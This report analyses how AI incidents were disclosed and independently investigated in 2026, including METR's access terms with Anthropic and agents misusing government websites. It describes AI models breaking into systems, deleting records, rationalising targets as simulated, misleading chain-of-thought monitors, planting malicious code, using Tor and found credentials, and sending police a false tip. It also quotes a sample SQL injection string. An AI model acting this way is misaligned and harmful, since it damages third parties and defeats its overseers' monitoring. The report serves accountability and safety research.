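Anthropic had looked for such cases in 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents happened in April.

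METR's involvement improved the evidence before METR published anything about it. Anthropic had already published the results of its first search, and it discovered the gap because it had to assemble records for someone else. It might eventually have found the January incident anyway.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

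The result is reassuring, with two reservations. First, the initial scan eliminated about 98% of the transcripts, so the result depends on how well that scan detected signs of internet access. Second, a model that judges another model's transcript can be misled by the reasoning in it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because Claude's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The larger search caught that incident, so it was evidently less easily misled. An outside team could check both steps by reading a random sample of the transcripts that Anthropic ruled out, much as METR tested OpenAI's data by tracing random messages.

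### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. On this account, Claude attacked real systems because its instructions had led it to believe the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude's chain of thought, in which Claude repeatedly referred to the internet as simulated.

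By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not change its actions much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

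Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. In July, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the September assessment, it added that the model had also deleted records.

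For six weeks, outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's first interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a policy blog post by thezvi, includes complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but legislators had received an explanation that nobody outside the company and its partner could test.

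Anthropic promised in July to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week, and it released a public copy with its September assessment. That goes further than the thirty raw snippets METR could quote in its report on OpenAI. Anthropic held back the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations and said it would work to release them later. Protecting those organisations is a reasonable ground for withholding passwords or customer records, but it would not justify withholding the reasoning text once those details had been removed. Even a complete transcript would not have let an outsider repeat the experiments that changed Anthropic's mind, because those required running the model.

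### The September agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR would have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It could also talk to employees, and Anthropic would let them share confidential information. The agreement was to run for eight weeks at first, and the two parties could agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

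These terms address several weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, whose fixed dates excluded both earlier warning signs and a later compromise. Access to older transcripts should let METR see whether Claude had behaved recklessly in earlier tests without doing harm. In July, Anthropic also said the talks covered sampling access to the relevant models. That would let METR repeat the restart experiments, which it could not do with OpenAI's deactivated model. The September assessment's summary of the signed agreement mentions access to transcripts and staff but not sampling access.

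Anthropic published this outline near the start of the work, so readers can later compare what the company promised with what METR says it received. The outline covers access and time but not METR's publication rights, which turned out to be the most contested part of such agreements.

No report on the four incidents appears to have come out by late November. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. METR's list of updates had no such report on 23 November. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's August report on OpenAI, but a report on four break-ins would probably have attracted press coverage. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, published on 8 November, described METR's investigation of the hacking incidents as separate from a report METR had just published. The most likely explanation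 is an extension, though neither party seems to have announced one. Until METR publishes its report on the incidents, there is no independent account of how much access it got.

### Who controls what METR publishes

Publication terms can vary a lot even between the same two organisations, as METR's other work with Anthropic in 2026 shows. Early in the year, METR studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* included a statement summarising redactions for all four companies, like the one METR later used for OpenAI.

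Anthropic had much more power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The review covers part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's own assessment of the dangers of its models. The three METR researchers reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks, though they made minor changes in response to its feedback. They called the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report.

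The terms of this review were already out of date when it appeared. METR had published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, listed METR's main proposals as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

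Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October in a post called "An update on independent evaluators". Six METR employees now had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could no longer veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It could still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quoted a further concession that lets METR publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

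An intermediate version of the agreement applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November as part of a project that began in August. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the October categories. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

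| METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Withhold non-public evidence, with no editorial control | Whether unmentioned redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| Review of 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing, in a statement Anthropic could have removed |
| Review of 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
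| Embedded team, terms of 15 October | Redact within narrow categories, with no veto | What METR thinks of the redactions |

### What a reader can infer from a report

Suppose outside investigators study 100 AI incidents. They find that the company's staff ignored a warning in 40 cases and that nobody did in the other 60. The investigators are honest, but the companies would like to hide 20 of the 40 embarrassing findings.

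If the companies have a veto, they block those 20 reports. Readers see 80 reports, 20 of which describe an ignored warning, so they think the problem occurs in 25% of cases instead of 40%, even though each published report is accurate. A reader who knows about an investigation may also become suspicious if no report appears, although the investigators may need more time.

Undisclosed redaction is worse than a veto in one respect, because it makes the published reports themselves unreliable. Suppose the companies allow all 100 reports to appear but delete any mention of an ignored warning from 20 of them. Readers then have 80 reports that mention no ignored warning, although there was one in 20 of those cases. Anyone relying on a single such report has a one in four chance of being misled.

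Now suppose the investigators can disclose that a company made redactions. To protect real trade secrets, companies also remove harmless technical details from 20 of the 60 reports in which nobody ignored a warning. Of the 80 clean-looking reports, 40 carry no redaction notice, and readers can trust them. The other 40 carry a notice, and 20 of those hide an ignored warning. If the investigators can also say whether the missing material was important to their conclusions, readers will know which 20 reports to ask about, though not what the company removed.

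The example assumes that the investigators write the same report under all three sets of terms. In practice, investigators who expect a veto may soften their draft. METR admitted after the OpenAI investigation that its hope of future access had affected some of its drafting decisions. The statement by Jurkovic and colleagues that Anthropic redacted nothing is still informative, because Anthropic had the right to delete text but not to make METR write something false. Readers cannot learn from it whether Anthropic ever vetoed another review.

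The November review shows how useful disclosure can be. According to Anthropic's public Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a veto, readers might never have learned how the two versions differed.

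METR's longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, published the same day, shows the limits of disclosure. A German translation, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's full statement on redactions. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR listed in a table the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

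METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that it saw relevant evidence, but they cannot judge whether the evidence supports it.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious argument when the evidence concerns training methods, but it is much weaker for an incident report, where most of the important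 evidence concerns what the model did, what staff noticed and how they responded.

### Access that depends on consent

Negotiated access can be fast, although Anthropic's case is mixed. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR eight days after admitting responsibility, and METR published its findings four weeks later. Anthropic took about six weeks to announce a signed agreement, and nearly four months after its first disclosure there were apparently still no outside findings. Wider access may be part of the reason, since METR has far more to read. The delay will have been worthwhile if the investigation explains why Claude behaved as it did.

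The evidence for depth of access is stronger. During the 11-week acceleration project, METR saw data on unreleased models and interviewed researchers. METR says one of its employees had earlier spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An investigator with a legal order can demand named documents, but would struggle to get this kind of cooperation. Anthropic's employees can now share information with the embedded team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. They would probably be more careful with a regulator who could fine the company.

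METR's access has also not kept it from publishing criticism. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which counts against the fear that a company will drop an evaluator after a bad review. But dropping METR would have been embarrassing, because it is the best-known evaluator and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators in September. A smaller organisation may be easier to drop.

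SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, so it needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, and CNA reported that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has an incentive to please Anthropic while it is judging the company's work. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions, but they get less access than METR's embedded team.

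Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's money. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and the incident investigation can continue past eight weeks only if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic says it intends to give METR enough time, which is encouraging, but METR could not enforce this.

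The embedded team also cannot see customer data, model architecture or communications protected by legal privilege. The privileged communications could matter most in an incident investigation, because messages to the company's lawyers may contain some of the frankest discussion of what staff knew. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but could make it harder for METR to notice that two developers' models are failing in the same way.

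Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. The number of transcripts, 481 million, supports his objection, although METR can use AI to read many of them, as it did at OpenAI. Even a larger team would lack the examiners' legal powers, and Anthropic could end the arrangement by declining to renew the agreement, which a bank cannot do with its supervision.

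Anthropic could reduce this dependence without waiting for a law. It could promise to let METR announce when an investigation ends, whether METR asked for more time and whether Anthropic refused. Readers would then know whether a report was missing because the work was unfinished or because Anthropic had withdrawn its invitation.

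## AI agents on government systems

In 2026, governments usually learned that AI agents had misused their websites when the developer found the incident in its own records weeks later and wrote to the agency. A government can call witnesses and demand documents, so it has more ways to investigate a break-in than Hugging Face or the companies that Claude attacked, but those powers made little difference to how governments first heard about the misuse.

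| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to the government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents on three other Australian statistics sites | June | Mid-August | September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents on US securities regulator and Census Bureau sites | Summer | During the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September, by OpenAI |
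| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, on a US Education Department site | 17 June | OpenAI still investigating on 25 September | 25 September, by the research lab Transluce | 25 September, by Transluce and the press |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 8 October | 9 October, by the police and Anthropic |
| Claude on other US government sites | Unclear | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October, by Anthropic, which named no agencies |

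In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, 29 more before it told the government and another 14 before the public heard. For the Philadelphia tip, the same stages took 72 days, 10 days and 1 day. Detection took longest both times, and a promise to notify victims quickly would not shorten it. A victim knows when it was notified and may be able to tell from its logs when the agent reached its systems, but it has to rely on the developer for the date of discovery.

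### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, kept an old website where researchers could look up aggregate Medicare statistics. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

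The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It turned to the Medicare portal around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. Several accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

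OpenAI found the incident during the review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff started testing the claim on 14 September, confirmed the flaw the next day and took the portal offline that evening.

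Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even with the extra month, its notice was inaccurate. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI still said that the agent had not accessed any individual patient's records.

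On 18 September, officials sent the minister responsible for Services Australia a briefing that repeated the original assurance about credentials. They rated the incident "low impact". The agency was still checking its own logs to see whether the model had done only what OpenAI described. No one else outside OpenAI had evidence to test that description.

At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, since it could have stayed silent and the agency had apparently not noticed the break-in for nearly three months.

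### Who told whom in Canberra

Much of this is public only because the victim was a government. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. No one could have used such a request to make Hugging Face publish its staff's messages. But the documents are about how officials handled the incident, so an independent safety researcher would learn little from them about why the agent broke in.

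Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September and the minister's advisers on 17 September. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. That afternoon someone in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, Services Australia's chief information security officer, whether he had involved the institute, and suggested doing so early the next week "as we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald replied that the work so far had been to verify the flaw, repair it and look for further damage. That was a sensible order for repairing a server, but it meant that the government's AI specialists became involved after most of the first decisions had been made.

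Officials were also worried about publicity. On 18 September they noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and planned to publish more within days. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare incident unless both sides agreed. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so an announcement could not have helped anyone repeat the attack on it. The agency still had decent reasons to wait, because it had not finished checking its logs and other old government systems might have had the same weakness. But the briefing to the minister also discussed media coverage, and outsiders cannot easily separate the security concerns from the worry about publicity.

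The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the break-in at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time. The government chose when to announce it but relied heavily on OpenAI for what it said. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

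OpenAI apologised four days later. Its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether all of the information involved should have been accessible. Another agent had received configuration data and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Agents had also tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

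Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab in San Francisco, had already found evidence of the attempts on the institute, and published it on the day of Albanese's announcement. Its paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), draws on the public records of a security service that opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. Agents had used the service to reach sites that their own environment blocked, which left public copies of their requests. Some of those requests, made on 20 and 21 June, were attempts to break into the institute's data pages.

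Transluce linked the hacking attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. It saw no sign that the attempts had succeeded, but warned that it could not see private scans or other routes. Outsiders could therefore show that "entirely normal" was too generous a description of one site. However, the three sites where Transluce found hacking attempts did not include the Medicare portal, so outsiders could not examine the break-in that had started the affair.

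A second team worked for 48 hours using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found that agents had got into staging environments, the copies of a website that developers use for testing. The team could not rule out access to sensitive data because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. OpenAI had ruled out access to medical records based on its own review. The two positions are compatible, but only OpenAI and the affected agencies have the records that could support OpenAI's stronger claim.

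### What OpenAI promised in Sydney

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even when it did not fully understand what had happened. He said staff had treated the Medicare incident as a technical matter, so they had looked for a technical contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had also begun monitoring models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. Kwon said this monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing.

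If that figure holds up, it matters more than the apology, because real-time monitoring shortens the delay that was longest in both the Medicare and the Philadelphia cases. But the figure comes from one case and was reported by the company whose conduct was under examination. Early notices will contain more mistakes, so agencies will need corrections as well as speed. The minister's briefing of 18 September is an example of what can happen when a first notice is passed to senior officials unchecked.

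The backlog explains part of the earlier delay. OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and that it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The earliest, weaker traces of agent activity that Transluce had published two weeks before also date from that month, though this may be a coincidence.

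Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. It was sound advice from an awkward source.

### OpenAI's agents on US agency sites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and had accessed Census Bureau data. One agent got the census data using login credentials it found online, and others posted SEC information on an online forum. All of the information was public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which follows reporting by the New York Times, adds that OpenAI had told the agencies in recent weeks and did not consider any of the incidents a breach.

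The agencies' replies supported the reassuring part of the company's statement. The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the census data was public. These replies more or less settle whether the agencies lost anything, but they do not explain why an agent logged in with credentials it happened to find, as OpenAI's agents also did at Hugging Face. Neither the company's statement nor the agencies' replies included any transcripts.

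Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was prioritising the most severe. That order makes sense for warning victims but works less well for learning from incidents, since minor ones can involve the same behaviour and are often easier to publish.

### Transluce and the Education Department

The government learned of one of the US cases from outside OpenAI. Transluce found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's civil rights data site on 17 June. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe tracing the requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request. The agents had sent their requests through the archive, which kept dated copies of what they asked for.

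For about 40 seconds the agents tried odd values, such as 0, -1 and 999, in the field that identifies a US state. Then they entered "1 OR 1=1", a basic form of SQL injection, which is an attack that inserts commands into a database query. Because 1=1 is always true, a badly built site would have returned every record, but the attempt failed.

Transluce also worked out what the agents were probably doing. The codes in the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web search problems from Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who had reported racial harassment. The agents therefore seem to have started hacking during an ordinary research task, as the agent on the Medicare portal did.

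The link to OpenAI is weaker. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the DeepSearchQA question. It would be odd for another company's agents to use that label, but anyone can add such a tag, and DeepSearchQA is public, so any developer can use it. Only about one in twenty requests had the tag, and the injection request, as Transluce published it, does not. It is linked to the others because it went to the same site through the same archive on the same day.

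Transluce cautiously described the agents as "appearing to originate from OpenAI", according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). It said it did not confidently attribute to OpenAI similar attempts on Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests carried attack code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication that government systems had been compromised, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*.

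OpenAI could probably settle the question about the Education Department site by comparing the archive's timestamps with its own transcripts. On 25 September it said only that it was still investigating. Transluce had brought its evidence to OpenAI and told the department that same day, when the New York Times also published the story. The owner of a vulnerable site normally gets more warning in coordinated disclosure, although this attack failed and left the department little to repair. The department replied that it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

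Transluce published its data along with its findings, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis in METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Transluce's data does not include the agents' reasoning, and Cable and colleagues say that without it they cannot tell what the run of odd state numbers was for.

### Anthropic's report of 9 October

By then, Anthropic had widened its own search from cybersecurity tests to other evaluations and its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the findings into four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting real forms, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to escape limits on a web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or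 local agencies. Anthropic considered the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

The best documented case is a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted the tip form, saying that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

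Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October, after completing technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The police announced the incident the next day and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. The last ten days are harder to defend, because an investigator could have wasted time on a false witness in a murder case, and a short warning would have taken very little effort.

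Police were both the victim and the authority that would normally investigate a false report. The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* notes that Pennsylvania law makes it an offence for "a person" to give police information they know to be false. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone. It says this view may change, which is wise because its first explanation of the July incidents, which also relied on what Claude had written, did not last.

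Anthropic named no other agency, saying that the organisations had asked it not to and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. For the same reasons, it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* attributes the request to some of the affected parties, so it may not have been unanimous. At least one other agency was identified anyway, when The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that Claude had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department site.

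One local government's property map sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser, and Claude used them to query the map's server directly. Other governments can use that description to check their own maps for the same flaw, even without knowing the agency's name. Anthropic gave no date for naming agencies that have fixed their sites.

Because the sites are not named, outsiders cannot look them up in public archives or ask the operators for logs, so for most of these cases they have to accept Anthropic's judgment that the impact was minimal. In Philadelphia, though, the police could confirm from their own records that the tip had led to no action.

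### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that President Trump had set up to oversee AI development and safety, responded immediately to Anthropic's disclosure. Ghaffary reported that administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Joe Gabriel Simonson, the FTC's director of public affairs, wrote on X that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and quickly remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional".

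The demand looks legally weaker than it sounds. Neither Ghaffary nor The Indian Express cites a statute, regulation or order behind it, or mentions a penalty, a definition of an incident or a deadline more exact than "immediately". A post on X or a press statement does not by itself create an enforceable duty. A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand, because the FTC was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices under existing law.

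The demand also concerns victims and officials more than researchers. Anthropic contacted the Force on 9 October, the day it published its report, and the Force announced, citing the company, that the activity had stopped. A developer could meet the officials' version of the demand by writing privately to each agency and fixing the problem, without releasing a transcript or informing the public.

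### An official tester's own incident

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models, published a technical report on agents that had taken unsanctioned actions in tests it ran itself. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky*, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to plant malicious code in a developer's software and used fake accounts to persuade the developer that the code was harmless. Mythos also left instructions and files that other agents could use to solve the institute's challenge. OpenAI's Sol model probably found them, according to Risky Bulletin.

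The institute became suspicious when it saw traffic leaving its test environment through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The agents had ordinary internet access and no obvious need to hide. According to the report, the model's own safeguards provided some restraint, since Mythos stopped itself from attacking PyPI.

The institute ran the tests, so it could spot the problem in its own network traffic, whereas Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had to wait for a developer to search old transcripts. It also admitted fault, even though its authority depends on running such tests safely. But like OpenAI and Anthropic, it was reporting on its own mistake.

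## Crimes by users: police referrals and child abuse imagery

When a person uses an AI system to plan a shooting or to make images of child abuse, the police have a human suspect and the developer holds part of the evidence. Developers also catch state-linked hackers using their models, but they can warn other companies about the hackers' methods without involving the police. Usually only the police can act on a threat of violence, but before a crime they may have no reason to ask a developer for information, so they depend on the developer to contact them.

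### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, she had described gun violence scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI decided not to alert them. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes its threshold for a referral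 as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

The magazine Mother Jones has since revealed some of what she wrote. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* repeats the magazine's finding that the banned account had discussed an attack on a real, famous shopping mall. If that is right, OpenAI's decision is harder to defend than its first statements suggested, though naming a target does not show that she had chosen a date or had a weapon.

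People who were at the school, and victims' families, are suing OpenAI. They allege that its investigators considered the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. In thirty complaints filed on 2 September, plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes OpenAI's Jason Kwon firmly denying that Lehane had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. His quoted remarks do not address whether the investigators recommended a call. No court has ruled on the allegations.

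The RCMP confirmed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* that OpenAI contacted it only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found her second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that to the police too. Mother Jones reported that, on the second account, ChatGPT had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged. A lower referral threshold could have led to a call about the first account in June 2025, but not about the second, because OpenAI did not know it existed.

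### How the referral policy changed

On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would now refer the June 2025 account to police under its revised criteria. O'Leary wrote that the criteria were now more flexible, to allow for users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

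According to the letter, the work with experts on these criteria took place "several months ago", so at least some of the change probably came before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Doing so might have brought this account to police attention in time.

After speaking to Sam Altman in March, Solomon said that OpenAI would review old cases and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that the company did not specifically confirm this. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reported that Altman had told the minister the review had already begun. Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

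In April, OpenAI publicly described its process. Trained staff review what the automated systems flag and escalate the more serious cases to investigators, who assess them against "structured criteria". The test in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is still "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", almost the same phrase the company had used to explain why it did not call the police about Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has changed how much evidence it requires before it considers a risk imminent and credible, but it has not published the criteria that would show how much it now requires.

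### Attempts to get the records

| Who asked | What they wanted | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
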